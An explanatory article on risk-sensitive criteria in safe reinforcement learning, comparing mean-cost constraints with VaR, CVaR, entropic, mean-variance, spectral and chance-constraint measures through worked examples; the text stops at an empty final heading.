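# Risk-sensitive criteria and limits on the tail of cost in safe reinforcement learning

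## Why a limit on average cost can leave dangerous episodes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that can also do damage, such as a robot that may hit people or a controller that may overload a power grid. The usual method is to assign a numerical cost to harmful events and require the average cost of a run to stay below a limit. But the average can stay below the limit even when a minority of runs far exceed it. Risk-sensitive criteria replace the average with a quantity that depends more heavily on those runs.

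### Rewards, costs and the constrained problem

At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ (for a delivery robot, this might be its position, speed and distance to nearby obstacles) and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. An episode $\tau$ is one complete run from a starting state to an end state or a time limit, and its return $R(\tau)$ is the total reward. This kind of problem is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that affects what happens next.

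Many algorithms discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that lies $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no time limit.

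Discounting gives less weight to safety violations that happen later in an episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 has a weight of about 0.007 when viewed from the start. An agent that breaks a rule on every step has an undiscounted cost of 1,000 but a discounted cost of about 100. Algorithms often train on discounted sums, while evaluations use undiscounted totals. Cost here means the undiscounted total unless the text says otherwise.

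That cost comes from a second signal, separate from the reward. Each step has a cost $c_t \geq 0$, and the episodic cost is the sum $C(\tau) = \sum_t c_t$. In Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, a running robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step on which it exceeds a speed threshold, and a navigating robot incurs cost when it enters a hazard. One could simply subtract such costs from the reward, but then someone has to fix an exchange rate between progress and harm in advance. It is easier to state a budget $d$ in units of harm, for instance "at most 25 steps over the speed limit". The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, does this:

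$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)] \leq d .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over infinitely many episodes of policy $\pi$. Averages dominate the field largely because they are convenient. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the popularity of this constraint to its sharing the structure of the reward objective. The expected total of (reward plus $\lambda$ times cost) equals the expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the expected cost, so a negative $\lambda$ turns cost into a penalty, and any algorithm that can maximise reward can maximise this combined total. The expected cost of an episode is also the sum of the expected costs of its steps, which lets an algorithm learn it step by step, whereas the cost of the worst tenth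 of episodes cannot be broken down this way.

### A policy that passes the test

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a small example of what the average leaves out. A policy runs for 100 episodes. In 90 of them it incurs no cost at all, and in the other 10 it incurs a cost of 100. The budget is $d = 25$. The mean cost is

$$\frac{90 \times 0 + 10 \times 100}{100} = 10,$$

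so the policy passes with room to spare. The average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is 100, four times the budget.

Two other policies have the same mean cost of 10. One incurs a cost of exactly 10 in every episode and never comes near the budget, while the other incurs no cost in 99 episodes and 1,000 in the last. All three policies are equally safe under the CMDP. Training also treats them the same because, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, the common method adjusts its penalty according to the gap between mean cost and budget.

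A limit on the mean cost also limits the tail, but only weakly. Because costs are never negative, the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes cannot contribute more than the whole mean, so their average is at most the mean divided by $\alpha$. A mean of 25 therefore allows the worst tenth of episodes to average as much as 250. Lowering the limit on the mean from $d = 25$ to $\alpha d = 2.5$ would keep the average of the worst tenth at or below 25, but it would also rule out good policies. The policy that costs 10 every time would fail, although none of its episodes exceeds 25. Distinguishing it from the 90/10 policy requires measuring the tail itself. The gap between mean and tail also appears in experiments. One standard algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming tested on a navigation task had a mean cost of 19 and an average of 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

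### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures of the tail, both from finance, recur throughout the subject. Each needs a level $\alpha$, which here always means the share of worst episodes, so $\alpha = 0.1$ refers to the worst 10%.

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest cost level that at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceeds. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf\{\, t : \mathbb{P}(C \leq t) \geq 1-\alpha \,\}.$$

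In the 90/10 example, 90% of episodes cost 0 or less, so $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.1} = 0$, even though the policy does serious harm one time in ten. It would still be 0 if the bad episodes cost 10,000 each, because VaR marks where the tail begins and doesn't measure how large the costs in the tail are. VaR can also jump when the share of bad episodes changes slightly. With 11 bad episodes in 100 instead of 10, $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.1}$ goes from 0 to 100.

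Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du .$$

The function $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at position $u$ when all episodes are sorted from lowest to highest cost, so the integral averages the costs of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. For a sample of 100 episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR is the average of the ten largest costs, which is 100 in the example. With 9 bad episodes it would be 90, so CVaR changes gradually where VaR jumps.

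Many texts write CVaR more simply as the expected cost given that cost is at least VaR, $\mathbb{E}[C \mid C \geq \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)]$. This is equivalent for continuous costs, but *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) explains that it is wrong for discrete ones, and episodic costs are usually discrete because they count steps. In the example, $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.1}$ is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the simple form gives the plain mean of 10.

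| $\alpha$ | VaR | CVaR | $\mathbb{E}[C \mid C \geq \mathrm{VaR}]$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR is 50 because the worst 20 episodes are the 10 bad ones and 10 of the 90 that cost nothing. CVaR counts only some of the zero-cost episodes because it "splits the atom" of probability at the VaR value, in the words of the talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) covers the general case.

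Another formula gives the right answer for lumpy costs and is much handier for training. It goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, whose method calculates VaR while it optimises CVaR. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) states it with $\alpha$ as the tail share:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_{t}\Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+\big] \Big\},$$

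where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. One picks a threshold $t$, works out the average amount by which cost exceeds it (counting episodes below it as zero), divides by $\alpha$, and adds $t$ back. The best threshold gives CVaR. In the 90/10 example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the choice $t = 0$ gives $0 + 10 \times 10 = 100$. The choice $t = 50$ gives $50 + 10 \times 5 = 100$, and $t = 120$ gives 120. Every threshold from 0 to 100 is equally good here, and VaR is the lowest of them. The attraction is that the right-hand side contains an ordinary expectation over all episodes, with no need to know beforehand which ones belong to the tail.

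Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} \leq d$. This is stricter than the CMDP limit but does not cap the cost of every episode. If nine of the ten worst episodes in 100 cost 20 and the tenth costs 70, their average is 25, so the policy passes when $d = 25$.

Notation varies between papers and can mislead. Many papers label the same quantity by the share of episodes outside the tail, so their 0.9 or 90% is $\alpha = 0.1$ here. Putting 0.9 into the formulas above gives the average of the worst 90% of episodes, which in the example is 11.1 instead of 100. Other papers measure low return instead of high cost, so their tail is at the bottom of the distribution. CVaR also has several other names, including expected shortfall, mean shortfall, mean excess loss and tail VaR. It is one of several measures that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

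### How policy search uses episodes

Policy search improves a policy by adjusting its parameters $\theta$ directly, usually in the direction that raises expected return fastest. That direction is the gradient of $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. The difficulty is that changing $\theta$ changes which episodes occur, and the agent does not know the environment's probabilities. Under policy $\pi_\theta$ the probability of an episode is

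$$p_\theta(\tau) = \underbrace{\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t} P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{environment}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{policy}},$$

with $\rho_0$ the distribution of starting states, $P$ the transition probabilities, and both products running over the steps of the episode. A rule of calculus, $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, turns the gradient of an average back into an average:

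$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \int \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, d\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The logarithm splits the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the transitions do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero. What remains is one term per step, $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, and the gradient becomes

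$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t} g_t\Big].$$

This is the score-function gradient, which contains no term for the unknown environment. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) credits the log-derivative identity and the REINFORCE method, which uses it, to a 1992 paper by Williams. To estimate the gradient, one runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and averages the bracketed expression over them. Each action becomes more likely in proportion to the return of its whole episode, though it makes little sense to credit an action with reward the agent earned before taking it. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of a tutorial on policy optimisation, explains that one can drop those earlier rewards. Doing so leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

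Nothing in the derivation depends on $R$ being a reward. Put $C(\tau)$ in its place and the formula gives the gradient of expected cost. Suppose that a robot makes a single choice per episode: with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ it takes a shortcut through a crowd, at a cost of 100, and otherwise it goes around at no cost. At $p = 0.1$ this is the 90/10 policy. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p = 0.9$, and the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p = -0.1$. The score-function average is therefore

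$$0.1 \times 100 \times 0.9 \;+\; 0.9 \times 0 \times (-0.1) = 9,$$

which agrees with the direct derivative of the expected cost $100p$, namely $100p(1-p) = 9$.

Only the bad episodes contribute to the estimated gradient of cost. If each episode has a 10% chance of being bad, a batch of ten has a 35% chance of containing none, and the estimated gradient is then exactly zero. When harm is rare, even the average cost is therefore hard to learn, and the tail of the cost distribution is harder to learn than the average.

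An optimiser tends to use whatever slack a constraint leaves, and a limit on average cost leaves slack for rare, high-cost episodes. If the shortcut earns the same robot more reward, a CMDP method can improve the policy by raising $p$ above 0.1. The best policy under the constraint reaches the limit at $100p = 25$, so it takes the shortcut in one episode out of four. With a limit of 25 on $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ instead, $p$ can be at most 0.025, or one episode in forty, because the CVaR is $100p/0.1$ for $p$ below 0.1.

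### From tables to deep networks

Researchers knew about the problem long before deep learning. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) grouped methods by what they change. Some methods change the optimisation criterion, meaning the quantity that the agent maximises or the constraints on it. Others keep the criterion and change how the agent explores, for example with demonstrations or advice from a teacher. García and Fernández acknowledge that the two groups overlap, because an agent with a different criterion also explores differently.

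They divided the criteria into four groups: worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained, and other, which included VaR. They used "risk-sensitive" in a narrower sense, for criteria with an explicit parameter that trades return against risk. A limit on CVaR has features of more than one group because it constrains a measure of the tail.

An example by Heger from 1994, which the survey reproduces, shows why people looked beyond the mean. One policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ but can end up with $44 + 2\gamma$. Another has an expected return of $310 + 2\gamma$ and never does worse than that. Maximising the mean selects the riskier policy because its expected return is one point higher. Heger instead proposed maximising the worst possible return. When Gaskett tried this in 2003 on a simulated cliff, the agent was so pessimistic that, according to the survey, the method may do more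 harm than good. Under this criterion, an outcome with a probability of one in a billion can determine the whole policy. CVaR lies between these extremes, approaching the mean as $\alpha$ goes to 1 and the worst case as $\alpha$ goes to 0.

The early experiments were small. García and Fernández note that one method that learns the distribution of returns and applies CVaR to it had proved effective only on a problem with 14 states.

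A year later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, listed risk-sensitive criteria first among six approaches to safe exploration. It argued for a principled method because designers cannot anticipate every failure by hand. They can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they cannot list every way an agent that runs a power grid might fail. The paper also noted that nobody had yet tested these criteria with deep neural networks, though this should be possible in principle for some of them, including a modified policy gradient. Researchers have since run such tests, including those by Tetteh and Fleming and those in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), which trained agents under CVaR constraints on safe navigation and safe velocity tasks.

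A criterion describes the policy we want at the end of training, so it can't ensure safe exploration by itself. To estimate the tail of cost from experience, the agent has to have bad episodes. García and Fernández make the same complaint about an older method, which had to visit error states such as helicopter crashes and bankruptcies repeatedly before it could learn to avoid them. Such episodes are acceptable in a simulator but not on a real helicopter, unless something else keeps the agent safe during training.

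### Chance in the environment and ignorance about it

Costs can vary from one episode to the next even when the designer has a perfect model of the environment, because the wind may gust, a pedestrian may step out, or the policy may pick actions at random. García and Fernández call this inherent uncertainty and distinguish it from parameter uncertainty, where the designer does not know the transition probabilities exactly because the data are noisy or too few. Collecting more data reduces parameter uncertainty but not inherent uncertainty.

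An agent can also be uncertain about the reward. Murphy describes agents that hold a probability distribution over an unknown reward function and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The spread of this distribution reflects what the agent has yet to learn, which is different from how much costs vary across episodes.

Limits on average cost and limits on the share of unsafe episodes are easy to confuse because guarantees about either one use the word "probability". *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy its method selects for execution keeps its expected cost within the budget $d$. That probability is over the randomness of learning and of sampling models, so it is not the share of episodes that are safe. The paper states that individual episodes may exceed the budget. The 90/10 policy could satisfy the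 guarantee however small $\delta$ is.

Tail limits on episodic cost restrict how badly episodes may turn out because of chance in the environment, but they take the transition probabilities and the cost signal as fixed. If a simulator contains no pedestrians, the CVaR measured in it leaves out collisions with pedestrians, however many episodes one runs.

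## Choosing how to measure risk

CVaR is one of several ways to summarize a distribution of episodic costs as a single number, and the choice among them can change which of two policies looks safer. Policy A, the 90/10 policy from before, has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest. Policy B has a cost of 20 in every episode. A looks safer by mean cost (10 for A, 20 for B) and by VaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ (0 for A, 20 for B), but B looks safer by CVaR at the same $\alpha$ (100 for A, 20 for B).

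Which policy is better depends on what the costs represent. If they are cents of wasted electricity, A is cheaper in the long run and the variation between episodes doesn't matter. If a cost of 20 is a scuffed floor and a cost of 100 is a broken leg, most people would want B. A risk measure $\rho$ assigns a number $\rho(C)$ to a random cost $C$, and choosing one means deciding how much weight to give bad episodes relative to ordinary ones.

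### The coherence axioms

Artzner and colleagues (1999), concerned with banking regulation, proposed four conditions that any sensible measure of financial risk should meet. A measure that meets all four is called coherent. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, apply these conditions to robots. They imagine an agency that requires a deposit of $\rho(C)$ before a robot may operate, to cover any damage it does.

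- **Monotonicity.** If $C_1 \leq C_2$ in every possible outcome, then $\rho(C_1) \leq \rho(C_2)$. A robot that does less damage whatever the weather needs no larger a deposit.
- **Translation invariance.** $\rho(C + k) = \rho(C) + k$ for a fixed amount $k$. A certain extra charge raises the deposit by exactly that charge.
- **Positive homogeneity.** $\rho(bC) = b\,\rho(C)$ for $b \geq 0$. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the deposit by 100 and changes nothing else.
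- **Subadditivity.** $\rho(C_1 + C_2) \leq \rho(C_1) + \rho(C_2)$. Running two robots together needs no larger a deposit than running them separately.

VaR breaks the last axiom. Suppose two robots both follow policy A and fail independently. Each has a VaR of 0 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, which is above 10%, so the VaR of their total cost is 100. An agency using VaR would ask neither owner for a deposit if the robots worked separately, but would demand 100 if they worked together. CVaR satisfies the axiom here. Both robots fail 1% of the time and exactly one fails 18% of the time, so the worst tenth of joint runs averages $(0.01 \times 200 + 0.09 \times 100)/0.1 = 110$, well below the sum of their separate CVaRs, $100 + 100 = 200$. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk, which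 Majumdar and Pavone cite as a sign of the axioms' influence.

They would also require that costs with equal distributions have equal risk, and that pooling costs which always rise and fall together does not reduce the total risk. The second condition matters for fleets because robots that share a neural network also share its mistakes. If both robots fail in the same episodes, their joint CVaR is 200, the sum of their individual CVaRs.

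Homogeneity is the most disputable of the four. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money, and justify homogeneity as a change of currency. Safety costs often aren't in money, and ten injuries in one accident may be more than ten times as bad as one. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, notes that others have challenged the condition and defines a wider class of risk measures that doesn't require it. These measures are still convex, meaning that the risk of a weighted average of two costs is never greater than the same weighted average of their risks.

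Coherence alone doesn't determine which risk measure to use. The mean cost satisfies all four axioms of coherence. So does picking one possible future and considering only its cost, which Rockafellar calls coherent but hardly to be recommended.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | Axioms it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[C]$ | 10 | 20 | none |
| Worst case | $\sup C$ | 100 | 20 | none |
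| Entropic, $\beta = 0.01$ | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$ | 15.9 | 20 | homogeneity, subadditivity |
| Entropic, $\beta = 0.1$ | same | 77.0 | 20 | same |
| Mean and variance, $\kappa = 0.01$ | $\mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\kappa}{2}\mathrm{Var}(C)$ | 14.5 | 20 | monotonicity, homogeneity, subadditivity |
| Mean and 3 standard deviations | $\mathbb{E}[C] + 3\sigma(C)$ | 100 | 20 | monotonicity |
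| VaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | quantile at $1-\alpha$ | 0 | 20 | subadditivity |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | mean of the worst share $\alpha$ | 100 | 20 | none |
| Half mean, half CVaR | $\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)$ | 55 | 20 | none |

### The worst case

Heger's worst-case criterion from 1994, applied to costs, minimises $\sup C$, the highest cost with any chance of occurring. Rockafellar points out that its great merit is that it needs no probabilities, only a list of possible outcomes. Its drawback is that almost any outcome is possible, so guarding against the worst one can require extreme caution. Majumdar and Pavone write that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". Used as a constraint, the worst case may rule out every policy. No building, for example, can withstand every conceivable earthquake.

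The worst-case criterion is also a problem for policy search, because neural-network policies usually give every action some probability, however small. Such a policy can produce any episode the environment allows, so its worst case doesn't depend on its parameters and there is no gradient to follow.

Researchers soon looked for milder versions of the worst-case criterion. García and Fernández describe one by Heger, also from 1994, which ignores the lowest returns if their total probability is below $\alpha$. This replaces the worst case with a quantile, in effect VaR. Gaskett tried a weighted average of the best and worst next action. With equal weights, the agent was about as pessimistic as under the pure worst case, although it sometimes reached its goal.

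### Exponential weighting

Howard and Matheson introduced the exponential criterion to Markov decision processes in 1972. Entropic risk, its usual form today, averages $e^{\beta C}$ over episodes and then takes the logarithm to return to units of cost:

$$\rho_\beta(C) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big], \qquad \beta > 0 .$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how steeply large costs count. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives the two limits: as $\beta$ goes to 0 the measure becomes the mean, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the worst case. Policy B scores 20 at every $\beta$, because its cost never varies. For A,

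$$\rho_{0.01}(A) = 100 \log\big(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{1}\big) = 100 \log 1.172 = 15.9,$$

$$\rho_{0.1}(A) = 10 \log\big(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{10}\big) = 10 \log 2203.5 = 77.0 .$$

A therefore counts as safer than B at $\beta = 0.01$ and far more dangerous at $\beta = 0.1$. The ranking reverses at $\beta \approx 0.015$. The bad episodes account for 23% of the average inside the logarithm at $\beta = 0.01$ and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$.

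One could choose the coefficient by asking a person which certain cost would be as bad as a 10% chance of a cost of 100. An answer of 20 implies a $\beta$ of about 0.015. With that $\beta$, a 1% chance of a cost of 1,000 is as bad as a certain cost of about 690, although both gambles have a mean cost of 10. Few people who answered 20 would expect this. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, say that selecting this parameter is often challenging and that the difficulty led researchers to other measures.

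The coefficient also depends on the unit of cost. Suppose an engineer doubles the rate at which the simulator logs hazard steps but leaves $\beta$ at 0.01. A's bad episodes now cost 200 and B's cost 40. A scores $100\log(0.9 + 0.1e^2) = 49.4$ against B's 40, so the ranking has flipped even though both robots behave as before. A homogeneous criterion would have kept the ranking. The same calculation shows that this criterion is not subadditive, since two copies of A that fail together score 49.4, which is more than the $15.9 + 15.9$ they score separately.

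In return, entropic risk is smooth in the cost and convenient to compute. The exponential of a sum is a product, $e^{\beta\sum_t c_t} = \prod_t e^{\beta c_t}$, so an algorithm can build it up one step at a time. This helps most when the transition probabilities are known. García and Fernández report that the criterion fits poorly with the standard methods for learning without a model. They name one notable exception, Borkar's variant (2001, 2002) of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience.

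### Mean and variance

For small $\beta$, entropic risk is approximately $\mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(C)$, so one can penalise the variance directly. This idea comes from Markowitz's 1952 work on portfolios. A's variance is $100^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 900$, so at $\beta = 0.01$ the approximation gives $10 + 0.005 \times 900 = 14.5$, close to the entropic risk of 15.9. At $\beta = 0.1$ the approximation gives 55, while the entropic risk is 77.

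García and Fernández criticise variance as a measure of risk, mainly because it penalises unexpectedly good outcomes as much as unexpectedly bad ones and can miss rare, severe events. Two policies show both faults. The first has a cost of 80 in 90% of episodes and 180 in the rest, while the second has a cost of 100 in 90% of episodes and zero in the rest. Both have a mean cost of 90 and a variance of 900, so no criterion based only on mean and variance can distinguish them. Yet over the worst 10% of episodes, the average cost is 180 for the first policy and 100 for the second.

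Penalizing variance can give a policy a worse score than another even if it never costs more. The second of these policies is better than one that costs 100 in every episode, because it costs the same except in occasional free episodes. But those free episodes add variance, so with one standard deviation added to the mean, the better policy scores $90 + 30 = 120$ against 100. This is the failure of monotonicity in the table.

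Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, nevertheless build on mean and variance, for a good reason. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean. It implies that if

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \sigma(C)\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} \leq d,$$

then at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceeds $d$, whatever the shape of the distribution. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the square root is 3. Policy A scores $10 + 3 \times 30 = 100$, exactly its CVaR, because two-point distributions like A are the worst possible for a given mean and variance. Other distributions pay for the guarantee. The policy with the occasional free episode scores $90 + 90 = 180$, although it can never cost more than 100. As a sufficient test of safety the formula is sound, but as a ranking of policies it can be perverse.

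### Weighting the quantiles

Spectral risk measures, which Acerbi introduced in 2002, sort the outcomes from best to worst and take a weighted average. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) defines them for returns; for costs the formula becomes

$$\rho_\phi(C) = \int_0^1 F_C^{-1}(u)\,\phi(u)\,du,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is again the cost at position $u$ in the sorted order. The weights $\phi(u)$ are non-negative, integrate to 1 and never decrease as costs get worse. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of $1/\alpha$ on the worst share $\alpha$ and 0 elsewhere gives CVaR. VaR does not qualify, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones beyond it.

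The useful new cases lie in between. With weight $\omega$ on the mean and $1-\omega$ on $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$, policy A scores $100 - 90\omega$, so B is safer unless $\omega$ exceeds $8/9$. A designer can also mix CVaRs at several levels, and Rockafellar shows that every such mixture is coherent. The designer then has to justify a whole curve of weights instead of one number.

Optimized certainty equivalents reshape the costs themselves. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, return to an idea they had introduced in 1986. In the cost form that *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* uses,

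$$\rho_g(C) = \inf_t \big\{\, t + \mathbb{E}[g(C - t)] \,\big\} .$$

One sets aside an amount $t$ for certain and pays a penalty $g$ on whatever the real cost exceeds or falls short of it by. The best choice of $t$ gives the risk. Three penalties recover measures already described:

- $g(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}(x)_+$ gives CVaR, by the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.
- $g(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}(e^{\beta x} - 1)$ gives entropic risk.
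- $g(x) = x + \frac{\kappa}{2}x^2$ gives mean and variance, with the best $t$ at the mean.

According to *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023), the formal definition requires a utility that never decreases and is concave, which for costs means a penalty that never decreases and is convex. The quadratic violates monotonicity because it starts to rise again once $x$ falls below $-1/\kappa$, which penalizes episodes for having very low cost.

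The family is attractive mainly because one algorithm works for every measure in it. For a fixed $t$, the formula is an ordinary expectation of a transformed cost. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to reduce the whole family to standard reinforcement learning on a slightly enlarged problem. A designer can then change the measure by changing $g$, but must look outside the family for reasons to choose a particular $g$.

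### How good is the case for CVaR?

CVaR has become the default tail measure in safe reinforcement learning, and the evidence so far largely supports that choice. It is coherent, it reflects how bad the worst episodes are, and its single parameter is easy to interpret. Doubling every cost doubles CVaR and leaves the rankings of policies unchanged.

Rockafellar shows that every coherent measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of alternative probabilities. For CVaR, the set contains every reweighting that makes no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as the designer thinks. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the bad outcome of policy A can be made ten times as likely, which makes it certain and raises the expected cost to 100. A limit on CVaR therefore gives some protection against underestimating the chance of an accident, but not against accidents missing from the simulator.

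One weakness of CVaR is that costs outside the tail don't affect it. A policy that incurs a cost of 25 in a tenth of its episodes and zero in the others has a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of 25, and so does a policy that incurs 25 in every episode and does ten times the total harm. Where ordinary harm matters too, the mean cost has to be included, either mixed with CVaR or as a second constraint.

Averaging within the tail causes a more serious problem. Take a policy that costs nothing except in one episode in 4,000, when it costs 10,000. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is

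$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 1/4{,}000}{0.1} = 25 .$$

The policy meets a budget of 25, yet over a million episodes it causes about 250 disasters, each 400 times the budget. It meets the budget because CVaR averages over the worst tenth of episodes, and almost all of those are harmless. In general, a limit of $d$ on CVaR lets an outcome of size $M$ happen with probability up to $\alpha d / M$ if nothing else goes wrong. By contrast, the policy's entropic risk is about 9,170 at $\beta = 0.01$, the setting that put A ahead of B.

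A smaller $\alpha$ makes the disasters visible in the CVaR, which is 2,500 for the same policy at $\alpha = 0.001$. Changing $\alpha$ can also reverse the ranking of A and B. A's CVaR is $10/\alpha$ for $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, so A counts as safer than B when $\alpha$ is above 0.5. Rockafellar suggests setting several limits at different cost thresholds, which he calls staircasing. A designer might require a CVaR of at most 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and at most 100 at $\alpha = 0.001$. The policy with the disasters would violate the second limit. Checking that limit takes far more episodes than checking the first, because only one episode in a thousand falls in the tail.

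### When failure is all or nothing

Some harms have no degrees. The drone hits the power line or it doesn't. A chance constraint limits the probability of that event directly,

$$\mathbb{P}(C > d) \leq \alpha,$$

which is the same as $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \leq d$. It does not matter here that VaR leaves out how far costs exceed the limit, because one failure is as bad as another. Majumdar and Pavone, who otherwise argue for coherent measures, accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions, and Chow and colleagues recommend VaR where there is a well-defined failure state. Tangri and Calliess give the examples of a margin call in finance and a robot destroying its own parts.

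In such cases, CVaR only adds an arbitrary number. If failure has cost $M$ and probability $p \leq \alpha$, CVaR is $Mp/\alpha$, so keeping it below $d$ means keeping $p$ below $\alpha d/M$. The designer is still limiting a probability, but has to invent a value for $M$ first. It is more honest to state the probability limit directly. Someone responsible for a fleet can then check it against the number of runs. With a limit of 0.001 and 10,000 episodes a year, they should expect up to ten failures.

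A chance constraint can also be written as an ordinary CMDP constraint. If each episode costs 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't, the expected cost is the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) subtracted that probability from the return, using an adjustable weight. The objection to average cost is therefore partly about how people define cost. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that expected cumulative cost spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory. A car, for example, has to keep its distance at all times because a collision takes only a single step.

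Their own method uses the exponential differently. They consider the probability of staying inside a fixed set of safe states for $n$ steps, which shrinks roughly as $e^{\lambda n}$ for some $\lambda \leq 0$. One controller tries to raise $\lambda$ while another minimises average running cost. If $q(s)$ is the chance that the next state is safe, the probability of surviving $n$ steps equals the expected exponential of the summed $\log q(s_t)$, taken over runs that remain safe. This has the form of entropic risk, but the probabilities fix the coefficient, so nobody has to choose it. The method does not by itself guarantee absolute safety. If each step has a 0.1% chance of leaving the safe set, $\lambda \approx -0.001$ and only 37% of runs survive 1,000 steps.

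Chance constraints are a poor fit when the size of the cost matters, because they depend only on whether an episode exceeds the budget. Once it has, further cost doesn't affect the constraint, so a policy that observes its accumulated cost can learn to stop limiting it.

### Objective or constraint

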